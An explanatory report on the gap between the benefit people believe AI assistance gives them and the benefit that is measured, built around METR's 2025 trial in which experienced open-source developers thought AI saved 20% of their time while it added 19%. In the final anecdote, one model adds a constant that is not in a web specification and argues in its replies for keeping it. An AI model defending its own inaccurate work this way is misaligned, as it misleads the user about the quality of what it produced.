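# Gaps between the benefit people think they get from AI assistance and the benefit that is measured

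## What perceived and measured benefit are, and how each is obtained

Most people who use generative AI to write text or computer code have some idea of how much it helps them, but that idea can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research institute METR in which experienced programmers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

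*Perceived benefit* is how a person says AI affected, or will affect, the speed, quality or value of their work. *Measured benefit* is the difference in a recorded outcome, such as minutes or errors, between work people did with AI and comparable work they did without it. The *perception gap* is perceived benefit minus measured benefit, so it is positive when people overrate the help they got and negative when they underrate it. METR's programmers thought AI saved them 20% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it, so the gap was 39 percentage points.

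The difference between perceived and measured benefit is meaningful only if both numbers describe the same outcome in the same unit. Few studies meet that condition. When METR reported on a survey of technical workers in 2026, the only study it knew of that had collected both survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same metric was its own 2025 trial.

### Why users cannot observe their own benefit

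Someone who writes a report with AI in forty minutes knows that it took forty minutes. To know what AI saved, they would also need the time that the same report would have taken on the same afternoon without AI, and that afternoon never happened. This missing half of the comparison is the *counterfactual*. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome for a unit $u$ (here, a task) under a treatment and $Y_c(u)$ is the outcome for the same unit without it, the effect of the treatment is

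$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u),$$

and nobody can ever see both terms.

Sometimes repetition gets around this. In Holland's example, you can flick a light switch on and off and, if nothing else in the room changes, fairly claim to know what the switch does. Work tasks can rarely be repeated this way. A programmer who has fixed a bug once already knows the fix, so a second attempt will be quicker with or without AI. A person who says how much AI helped is therefore comparing a real task with an imagined one, and any mistake about the imagined task carries over into the answer. There is also reason to expect these mistakes to lean in one direction. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* that people have some inner sense of how their own thinking is going, but not of what a language model is doing.

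Researchers cannot observe the effect on a single task, so they estimate an average effect instead. They apply the treatment to some units, withhold it from others, and compare the two averages. The average effect does not show how many tasks benefited. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, calculated in the preprint *Counting the Bandages* that METR's data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. So a programmer who says AI saved her an hour on a particular bug may well be right, even if AI slowed work down on average.

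### Ways of asking

A *forecast* is a guess made before the work starts. METR's programmers listed their tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take without any AI tools and with AI used as well as they knew how. Researchers can convert the two estimates into a percentage and compare it with the measured result, and they can use the no-AI estimate as a measure of the task's difficulty. But forecasting a task also means thinking about it, which may change how long it then takes. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The efficiency-gain illusion* by taking forecasts from one group of people and completion times from another. Their design can show that people are wrong on average, but not which people are wrong.

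A *retrospective estimate* is made after the work is done. METR's exit survey asked participants for one number covering all their work in the study: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. To answer, participants had to remember the work as well as imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The question is also easy to answer slightly wrong, since a programmer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time should answer 1.25 but could easily type 1.2.

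General surveys usually don't ask about a particular task. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), respondents estimated how long a software task that traditionally takes one working day would take with AI, and about 95% gave answers that implied a gain. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported an average fall of 3.8% in their working time, though roughly half reported a change close to zero. These results need not conflict, because people answering the first question could picture a task that suits AI, while the second figure spreads the saving over a whole week of work, including meetings and email. Neither survey has a measurement to check the answers against.

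A *rating of ease* records how the work felt. METR's programmers scored the effort of each task from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues used a short form of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding, rushed and stressful a task was and how hard the person had to work. People can observe their own experience, so the rating misleads only when someone reads it as evidence about time.

### Ways of measuring

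In a *randomized trial*, chance decides who or what gets AI, so the groups differ only by luck and by AI. METR randomized by task. After a programmer had listed and forecast the tasks, METR used a simulated coin flip to assign each one to "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed". Everyone works under both conditions, so differences in speed between people don't bias the comparison. Fixing the tasks beforehand also limits how much AI can change what counts as a task. But the design needs people who will do about half of their chosen work without AI, and they can quietly leave out tasks they would hate to do by hand. METR (2026) encountered this in a second trial.

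The alternative is to randomize by person, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing, as in the group whose completion times Yu and colleagues recorded. This gives participants less reason to hold back particular tasks, but it gives AI enthusiasts more reason not to take part. It also makes the estimate less precise for the same number of tasks, because people differ so much in speed. Either design can produce a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

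Trials have other weak spots:

- Participants know whether they have AI, and may work differently because of it.
- Small effects need a lot of data. Lijo estimates that METR's 246 tasks from 16 programmers gave a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect of about 25%, and that an effect of 10% would have needed around 1,350 tasks.
- Somebody has to record the time. METR's programmers logged their own hours, which sounds worrying, but when Becker and colleagues used the length of screen recordings instead, the slowdown was 25%, against 24% from the logged hours for the same tasks.
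- Time itself gets harder to define when a programmer sets an AI agent running and turns to an unrelated job while it works.

*Records of output* are easier to collect and cover far more people. Lines of code and pull requests (proposed changes to a software project, submitted for review) are logged automatically. Becker and colleagues object that both can rise while productivity stays the same, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or people may split one job into several pull requests. When AI use isn't randomly assigned, heavy users may also differ from light users in ways unrelated to AI.

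*Expert review* assesses the quality of the finished work. Lijo recommends that an auditor check the final product from both conditions without knowing which pieces involved AI, and counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back. This catches errors that timing the work would not reveal, but reviewers miss some errors too, and the review does not measure how long the work took.

### The formula, and why "20% faster" is not "20% less time"

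Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1.$$

Throughout this report, a negative percentage (such as −20%) means that the work took less time with AI, and a positive percentage (such as +19%) means that it took more.

Speed is a different quantity from time. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. If AI cuts the time by 20%, the task takes 80 minutes. If AI makes the person 20% faster, they do 1.2 times as much work per minute, and the task takes 100 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 minutes. The difference is small here, but it grows as the effect gets larger. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises speed or value. When it refers to speed, it is a third way to express the same change.

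| Minutes with AI, for a task of 100 minutes without it | Change in completion time | Change in speed | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50% | +100% | 2x |
| 80 | −20% | +25% | 1.25x |
| 83 | −17% | +20% | 1.2x |
| 119 | +19% | −16% | 0.84x |
| 200 | +100% | −50% | 0.5x |

The literature uses "speedup" loosely. Becker and colleagues use it for a reduction in time, which they concede in a footnote is "a mild abuse of language". METR's report on its second trial gives "a speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18% less time, although the minus sign makes it look like a slowdown.

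The result also depends on how a study averages. Suppose AI increases the time for one task from 10 minutes to 20 and reduces the time for another from 100 minutes to 80. Total time falls 9%, from 110 minutes to 100. But a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives each task's proportional change equal weight, shows a 26% increase. Both figures are correct. An employer paying for hours would care about the total, while the proportional average describes what happens on a typical task. METR's headline figure comes from a regression on logarithms, which matches the formula above only if the times are about equally scattered with and without AI. Lijo recommends that reports state which average any headline number uses, and that seems right.

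### Time, effort, quality and value

People who say that AI "helps" may mean at least four things, of which saving time and saving effort are the easiest to confuse. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, people who did simple tasks with AI rated the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who worked alone, but completion times did not differ overall. The correlation between time and effort was only 0.26. Participants who felt that AI had made the job easier were probably right, but would have been wrong to conclude that it had also made the job quicker.

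People can distinguish satisfaction from time saved when asked about each separately. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers said they were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Both figures are self-reports, so they can't show whether the engineers' judgments were accurate. They do show that satisfaction is a poor proxy even for the time users say they save.

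Measuring only time is most misleading about quality. Lijo imagines two analysts who each need a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the AI's draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst is much faster but leaves the two wrong figures for somebody to deal with later. Lijo suggests reporting time and errors side by side, along with the correction time per error at which they balance. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. This is better than any single combined score because it leaves the people who know how bad an error is to make that judgement.

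Value is the hardest of the four to measure. METR's survey report gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken much longer without AI, so the time saving looks large, but the project may hardly have needed a dashboard. More generally, METR (2026) argues in a note on task substitution that time savings on the tasks people choose once they have AI will tend to overstate the gain in value.

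### Why the gap matters

Most decisions about AI at work are based on perceived benefit, because it is the only kind available. A user decides whether to hand over a task by guessing how much time or effort that will save. A manager renews a subscription because the staff say they like the tool. If either judgment is wrong, ordinary experience may do little to correct it, because no one sees how the same task would have gone without AI.

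The stakes are higher inside AI companies because AI might greatly speed up AI research itself, in a self-reinforcing loop. This possibility is one of METR's reasons for studying programmers, and some of the evidence on how far the speedup has gone consists of employees' opinions. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards (developer reports on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 drew on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that the card for Claude Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people. METR still wants companies to run such surveys, since they are cheap and can cover questions that a trial cannot. It recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers in preference to the individual contributors whose own work is being assessed.

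## The 2025 METR trial: design and results

METR ran its trial between February and June 2025 because earlier studies could not show how much AI speeds up programmers in their ordinary work. Some used artificial exercises, which are short and self-contained and often resemble code in an AI model's training data. Others examined real work but measured output in lines of code or pull requests, both of which AI can inflate. Becker and colleagues instead asked experienced programmers to list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly selected the tasks on which the programmers could use AI.

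### The programmers and their projects

METR looked for people who already contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It asked its professional contacts, posted in programming communities on Reddit, and wrote to active contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 who had enough history on their project and enough time to take part. Several left early. METR also stopped collecting work from three people, two because their projects had paused development and one for cheating on many of the first tasks.

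The 16 developers who remained typically had more than ten years' experience as software engineers. They also knew their projects well, having worked on them for five years and made 1,500 changes on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. Most of the projects had strict rules about what code they would accept, so a careless change was unlikely to get past a reviewer.

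METR paid participants $150 an hour in both conditions. A bonus for each finished task would have rewarded speed, but METR thought it might also lead people to split up their tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay gave participants no financial reason to rush, but this was equally true with and without AI.

### Fixing the tasks before the coin flip

Each programmer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other jobs that the project needed anyway. METR asked them to keep each task to two hours or less and to split larger ones. Before METR assigned a task to a condition, the programmer described it briefly and forecast how long it would take with and without AI.

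One of these tasks came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences was treating every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The programmer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip put the task in the no-AI group, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

Programmers listed their tasks before learning which ones they could use AI for. Otherwise, they could have proposed tasks that suit AI whenever they were going to have it, and the two groups of tasks would not have been comparable. They could still abandon a task after learning that they had to do it without AI, so METR also asked them to commit to finishing everything on the list. They finished most of the tasks, but ran out of time on seven no-AI tasks and six AI-allowed tasks, and deliberately dropped another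 24, most often because the task had turned out to be too hard. Among programmers who left nothing unfinished for lack of time, AI-allowed tasks took 21% longer, close to the main result.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours each on average. METR assigned 25 early tasks by a slightly different random procedure, and leaving those out changes the estimate by only one percentage point, to 20%.

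### What "AI allowed" meant

In the AI-allowed condition, programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. In the other condition, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. They could still use search engines, some of which use AI in the background.

Most of the programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an AI agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. METR paid for the subscriptions and gave each programmer a half-hour introductory call that included basic training in the agent. Before the trial, 93% had used language models, but only 44% had used Cursor.

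METR had staff label what happened in a sample of the screen recordings. Among 44 recordings of AI-allowed tasks, programmers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, the same model in its slower "thinking" mode in 25%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%. They prompted no model in about 16%. Programmers also used AI in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed, in at least one case apparently by accident.

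The trial compared tasks on which programmers were allowed to use AI with tasks on which they were not, which is slightly different from comparing use with non-use. Programmers could leave AI unused when it was allowed or use it when it was not. Either would make the two groups of tasks more alike and normally pull the estimate towards zero, so neither is likely to have created the slowdown.

### Who measured the time

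After each task, the programmer recorded how much time they had actively worked before the pull request was ready for review and on any changes after a reviewer had seen it, as two separate figures. Neither included time spent waiting for a reviewer.

The total time for each task included work after review, so a fast AI draft that needed a lot of repair would have gained no advantage. This work averaged 15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. For 27 tasks that had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, METR filled in the average for their condition. It then tested extreme guesses, adding an hour to every unreviewed task in one condition and nothing to those in the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

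The "measured" times in this trial were also self-reports, which matters because the study's best-known finding is that participants misjudged their own speed. Screen recordings provided a check, since their length does not depend on anybody's memory or opinion of AI. They showed almost the same slowdown as the logged times for the same tasks. Any bias in the logged times would also probably have made the slowdown look smaller, because a programmer who believes that AI saves time would, if anything, log too little time on the AI tasks.

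The programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, though they may have recorded their hours accurately. They told METR at the end that AI had made them faster, but the times they had logged for each task added up to a slowdown. The mistake would not have been obvious from their own logs, because each programmer had completed about 15 tasks on average, ranging from minutes to hours of work, and had done each task either with AI or without it.

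### From logged times to 19%

The simplest estimate divides the average time for AI-allowed tasks by the average for no-AI tasks, which gives a slowdown of 34%. This overstates the slowdown because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. The programmers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. A difference that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it does not suggest a problem with the randomization.

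Becker and colleagues correct for this with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. The number $\delta$ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. That leaves $\beta$, which is the difference that allowing AI makes to the logarithm of the time for tasks with the same forecast. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the change in completion time is

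$$S = e^{\beta} - 1.$$

A $\beta$ of about 0.174 gives $S = 0.19$, the 19% in the headline.

The programmers badly misjudged the effect of AI, but the regression uses only their forecasts of how long tasks would take without it, as a guide to which tasks were harder. If every forecast had been half the true time, the logarithm would turn that error into a constant, which $\alpha$ would absorb, leaving $\beta$ unchanged. The programmers also made these forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts.

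The adjustment accounts for much of the drop from 34% to 19%, though probably not all of it. The AI-allowed tasks had forecasts about 9% longer, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives roughly 1.23, or a 23% slowdown. The rest may come from using logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very long tasks. The median forecast was almost the same in both groups, so the extra difficulty seems to have come mostly from the longest tasks.

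METR reports a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the data are compatible with AI having added almost nothing to these programmers' time or more than a third. Other versions of the regression gave similar estimates. The 246 tasks are not fully independent evidence, because they came from 16 people and one person's tasks may resemble each other. When METR allowed for this by repeatedly resampling both programmers and tasks at random, the interval became somewhat wider. Because the original lower end was only 2%, a small widening could be enough to include zero.

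METR published the data, so other people can fit their own models to it. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, offers the dataset as teaching material for statistics courses.

The slowdown was spread across short, medium and long tasks, so a few unusual tasks do not explain it. At nearly every percentile of completion time, tasks took longer when AI was available. METR also estimated the effect for each programmer separately and found a slowdown for 75% of them, but each programmer did too few tasks for these estimates to show reliably who benefited.

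### What the programmers expected, and what they reported afterwards

METR calculated the programmers' overall forecast by dividing their average predicted time with AI by their average predicted time without it. Across all 246 tasks, these averages were about 85 and 112 minutes, a predicted saving of 24%. METR asked them to forecast their time using AI "to the best of your ability", which is slightly more demanding than being allowed to use it. That difference could explain a small overestimate, but probably not why they predicted a speedup when AI slowed them down.

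The retrospective estimate came from question 11 of the exit survey, which asked "How much did AI decrease or increase the time it took you" to complete the tasks done "as part of this experiment". The wording mentioned both directions, so it did not push people towards reporting a gain. The question was about time, but the answer options were in terms of speed. METR converted the answers into ratios of times and averaged them, giving more weight to programmers who had completed more tasks, which produced an estimated saving of 20%.

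After weeks of using the tools on work they knew well, the programmers changed their estimate by only four percentage points. They still believed their forecast had been about right.

METR also asked outsiders to predict the result while the trial was still running and METR did not yet know it. The forecasters were 34 economists, mainly academics and PhD students, and 54 machine-learning experts from universities and leading AI companies. They received a detailed description of the design, a list of the projects, and preliminary figures on the programmers' experience with AI. These figures understated that experience, putting the share who had used Cursor at 25% when it was 44%. The correct figure would presumably have made their forecasts even more optimistic.

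On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Becker and colleagues give the full range of forecasts in the first version of the paper. Three-quarters of each group predicted a saving of at least 20%. The least optimistic machine-learning expert predicted no change, and at least one economist predicted that AI would increase the programmers' completion time by 82%, far more than it did.

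The experts had some money at stake. METR offered most of them up to $50, with a payment that fell with the square of their error:

$$\max\left(0,\ \$50 \times \left(1 - (\text{true answer} - \text{guess})^2\right)\right)$$

The "answer" was the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, which turned out to be about 0.84. Somebody who predicted 39% less time, a ratio of about 1.64, would have missed by 0.8 and earned around $18. The authors acknowledge that, because of the floor at zero, the rule doesn't always reward people for stating their true belief. The incentives were modest, but the forecasts were carefully considered and came from people who knew what the trial would measure.

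| Estimate | Change in completion time | Gap from the measured +19% |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 43 points |
| Programmers, after the trial | −20% | 39 points |
| 34 economists | −39% | 58 points |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 points |

All four groups were wrong in the same direction, but the programmers were less wrong than the experts, even before they started. The programmers knew their own projects, and perhaps suspected that AI would help less there than it does in general.

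The evidence that people overestimated how much AI helped them is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, as METR (2025) points out in a note on how it presented the findings. METR considered titling its main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup" instead of referring to a slowdown, partly because the confidence interval comes close to zero but stays far from every forecast. Even if the true effect were at the favourable end of the interval, a slowdown of just 2%, the programmers' retrospective estimate would be 22 percentage points too high.

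### Good forecasts of the tasks, bad forecasts of AI

The programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would be long and which would be short. On tasks where AI was allowed, the correlation between their forecasts of the time needed with AI and the actual times was 0.64. On tasks where AI was not allowed, the correlation between their forecasts of the time needed without AI and the actual times was 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would mean that actual times rose in a perfectly straight line with the forecasts, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.)

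This is compatible with being wrong about AI, because a correlation isn't affected by errors that change every forecast by the same proportion. If three tasks are forecast to take 30, 60 and 90 minutes but actually take 45, 90 and 135, the correlation is 1 even though every task took 50% longer than forecast.

On average, the programmers seem to have been nearly right about how long their work would take without AI and far too optimistic about their work with it. The published averages allow a rough estimate. If tasks averaged two hours overall, and AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer than the rest, then the no-AI tasks must have averaged about 100 minutes and the AI-allowed tasks about 135. The programmers had forecast 106 minutes for the tasks they did without AI and 87 minutes for the tasks they did with AI allowed. This is evidence against the idea that they were optimistic about all of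 their work.

The programmers had some sense of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much time the programmers had predicted AI would save. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to cut the time by a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. Becker and colleagues warn against reading much into any single comparison of this kind, because the groups are small and they made many comparisons. But if the pattern is real, a programmer's feeling that AI will help more with one task than another could be worth acting on, even if the programmer greatly overestimates the time it will save on both.

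### What the result covers

Becker and colleagues are unusually explicit about which conclusions the trial does not support. They do not claim that their programmers or projects are typical of software development, or that AI fails to speed up most programmers. They make no claims about other kinds of work. People with much more practice using AI might have saved time, and so might the trial's programmers if they had used the same models in a better way. Even within the trial, AI probably sped up some of the work.

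Some of these limits come from who took part. Someone who has worked on a project for five years has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer who doesn't know the code, and the authors say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The next section discusses how far this and other features of the trial explain the slowdown.

The trial also measured only one kind of benefit, time saved. Nate Rush, who led it with Becker, told Davison in the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that time is just one aspect of productivity, and that the trial does not fully explain why the programmers' perception was so far off.

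Programmers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. In its progress report for the summer of 2025, METR (2025) describes the finding as a snapshot of what AI could do early that year in one specific setting. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, although its second trial could not reliably show by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools. The 39-point gap was also measured only with the older tools, but it reveals an error in people's judgment, which a better model does not automatically correct.

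## Why the developers were slower, and why they thought they were faster

The trial's results need two explanations, one for why the work took longer with AI and one for why the programmers believed the opposite. Explaining one doesn't necessarily explain the other, because people can notice when a tool wastes their time, and they can also overrate a tool that does save them time. METR investigated the slowdown in some detail but has much less evidence about the misperception.

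### METR's twenty candidate explanations

Becker and colleagues listed 20 features of the programmers, the projects, the AI tools and the experiment that might have caused the slowdown. They checked each one against the surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for nine. A later version of their paper adds a 21st possible cause, that programmers who rely heavily on AI were less likely to take part, but the evidence on this is also unclear.

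This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. The researchers randomized which tasks the programmers could do with AI, but not which tasks were familiar or which projects were large, so a bigger slowdown on familiar tasks could have a cause other than familiarity. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 irrelevant features should also look relevant by chance. Becker and colleagues call the analysis "speculative, suggestive evidence", which seems about right.

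The previous section covered four of the six unlikely explanations: cheating, abandoned tasks, the way METR measured time and its choice of regression. The other two are outdated models and an unfamiliar code editor. Most programmers used what were then leading models. Some worked in Cursor when they could use AI and in a quite different editor when they could not, which might have slowed them down on the AI-allowed tasks. But programmers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI.

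### The five explanations with some support

Of the explanations for the slowdown, the programmers' familiarity with the work has the best support. In the second half of the trial, METR had them rate their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5 before starting, and say how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they expected to do without looking much up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. The programmers' comments fit the pattern. One, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer records or shares a change), said the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said an agent had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code. These comments are also perceptions, so they can't confirm that AI saved the three hours.

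A related explanation is that the programmers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. He knew about the case because he knew what data the code would process, and he found this kind of knowledge very hard to put into a prompt. Another said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. The only evidence for this explanation is what programmers said.

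The size and complexity of the projects may also have slowed the developers. One programmer complained that AI had made strange changes in other parts of the code, which he then had to find and remove, and that it "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Becker and colleagues suggest that AI would have helped more on small, new projects like those in some earlier trials. This is plausible, but they base it on comments and an analogy with other research, not on a comparison between the larger and smaller projects in the trial.

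The AI's output was unreliable, and the programmers in METR's study accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions that Cursor generated. That figure excludes three people who used their own subscriptions. When the programmers rejected a suggestion, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and wrote the code himself. Accepted suggestions also needed work. All of the programmers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line of it.

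A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that a tool wastes time, since one good suggestion can make up for several bad ones. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and prompting the AI, waiting and checking its answer take 25. If the answer is usable, the programmer saves 35 minutes. If it isn't, the programmer has lost 25 minutes and still has the whole job to do. With usable answers 44% of the time, the average is

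$$25 + 0.56 \times 60 = 58.6 \text{ minutes},$$

a saving of just over a minute. If checking took five minutes longer, AI would slow the programmer down. The numbers are invented, but they show how a tool that saves more than half the time when it works can still be nearly worthless on average.

The fifth explanation is over-optimism. The programmers could choose not to use AI, so if they had wanted to finish quickly and had known that AI was slowing them down, they should have stopped using it, and the slowdown would have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues suggest that they kept using AI because they thought it was helping. This explains how a slowdown could last for months without anybody correcting it, but at least one of the other explanations must also be true to explain why using AI took longer.

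### Where the time went

METR labelled 128 screen recordings, totalling 143 hours, with what the programmer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The labels covered writing code, testing and debugging, reading and searching, managing files and versions, prompting AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and being idle. METR then dropped recordings that involved cheating, had long broken stretches, or differed in length from the logged time by more than 20%. This left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours.

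When programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. Prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output took up part of the difference. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took about 4%. They also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle, with nothing happening on the screen. They may have been waiting for the AI during some of this idle time. One programmer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked, although another said he had never waited more than about 20 seconds.

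For a task that took 119 minutes with AI, reviewing and waiting would take about 15 minutes, a large part of a 19-minute slowdown. But that figure leaves out the time added by prompting and idling, and any time saved on coding. The recordings therefore show what the programmers did differently, but not which activity caused the delay. They are also not a random sample of the work, because METR labelled shorter recordings first and many programmers did not record small changes they made after a review.

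### What someone has to get wrong to believe in a 20% saving

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, as in METR's headline result. A programmer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% is estimating, at least implicitly, both how long the task took and how long it would have taken without AI. The belief requires the first estimate to be 80% of the second. The true ratio is 119%, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

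If the programmer is right that the task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they must think it took 80 minutes with AI. It actually took 119, so they have lost track of 39 minutes, about a third of the time they spent. If they instead correctly remember spending 119 minutes, they must think the task would have taken 148.75 minutes without AI (119 ÷ 0.8), which is 48.75 minutes too many.

The error can also be a mixture of the two, and then neither part needs to be very large.

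| | Time with AI (minutes) | Time without AI (minutes) | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 119 | 100 | +19% |
| Wrong only about time spent | 80 | 100 | −20% |
| Wrong only about time without AI | 119 | 148.75 | −20% |
| Wrong about both by the same proportion | 97.6 | 122 | −20% |

In the last row, the programmer remembers the task as 18% shorter than it was and overestimates by 22% how long it would have taken without AI. Errors of that size seem plausible for someone looking back over weeks of work, and together they make a 19% slowdown look like a 20% saving.

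The trial offers some evidence on whether the programmers misremembered how long the tasks took with AI or overestimated how long they would have taken without it. The programmers logged their time after each task, accurately as far as the screen recordings can show, so they probably knew how long they had spent when they stopped work. But METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after the last task, long enough for them to forget some of those times. They had forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, and the tasks actually took about 135 minutes with it. Anyone who remembered the 135 minutes and still believed in a 20% saving would have had to raise their estimate of the time without AI from 116 minutes to about 169.

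The developers might have overestimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI. When a task drags on, people naturally conclude that it was harder than it looked. A programmer who expected to need an hour and spent two may decide that the job would have taken two and a half hours without AI, and credit AI with saving half an hour. Someone who reasons this way could keep believing that AI helped after almost any delay. This is only a conjecture, however, because the exit survey asked for a single ratio. A future trial could distinguish this error from misjudging the time spent by asking participants separately how long each task took and how long it would have taken without AI.

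### Possible causes of the misperception

The most popular explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. Some of METR's programmers found the work easier with AI. One said it "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. METR found that 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Becker and colleagues think a mistaken belief about speed is unlikely to be the only reason, and that the programmers must have been getting something of value from it.

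But METR raises the point to ask whether programmers were knowingly giving up speed for comfort. That trade could explain the slowdown but not the misperception, because a person making it would know that AI was slower. To show that ease creates an illusion of speed, METR would have needed to check whether the programmers who felt the largest drop in effort also overestimated their savings the most. With 16 people, even that comparison would have been very rough. Yu and colleagues' experiments, discussed in a later section, address the question more directly.

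People might also forget the time they spend waiting for the AI, but the recordings make this unlikely to be the main cause. If waiting took up 4% of a 119-minute task, forgetting all of it would remove about five minutes, and forgetting all the reviewing as well would remove about 15 in total. Someone who was wrong only about the time spent would have to forget 39 minutes. Idle time could add to the forgotten time, but the programmers seem to have included these minutes in their logs, since the logs and the recordings gave nearly the same slowdown.

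Vivid successes are harder to rule out as a cause of the overestimate. The programmers averaged between eight and nine AI-allowed tasks each, which took about 19 hours. To believe AI had saved 20% of their time, they would need to think it had saved them a little under five hours. A single memory like the three hours one programmer thought he had saved on Git hooks would account for more than half of that. Failures might be less memorable if they were mostly small delays, such as a rejected suggestion or a few lines to tidy up. METR did not test this.

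Another possible explanation is that the programmers, who had predicted that AI would reduce their task time by 24%, later repeated a slightly lower figure without thinking much about the tasks. More than one of these causes could have applied, and the trial wasn't designed to distinguish between them. METR investigated over-optimism as a possible cause of the slowdown, but did not look as closely for the causes of the over-optimism.

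### One participant's experience

The programmer who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, has described his part in the trial. He knew the project, which has more than a million lines of code, better than anybody. He worked on 19 tasks over about five weeks of weekends, nine with AI allowed and ten without. Looking back, he was not very surprised that AI had slowed him down even though it had felt helpful.

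He was most surprised that the agent's work did not fit in with the existing code. When he asked it to write a lot of similar tests, it repeatedly failed to follow conventions that it could have copied from neighbouring files. After he refined his instructions, it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong in some bizarre way, which forced him to start a new session. It was also bad at turning the official specifications of web features into code, apparently because it relied on older versions it had seen in training. One model kept adding a constant that was not in the specification, and its replies to him argued for keeping it.

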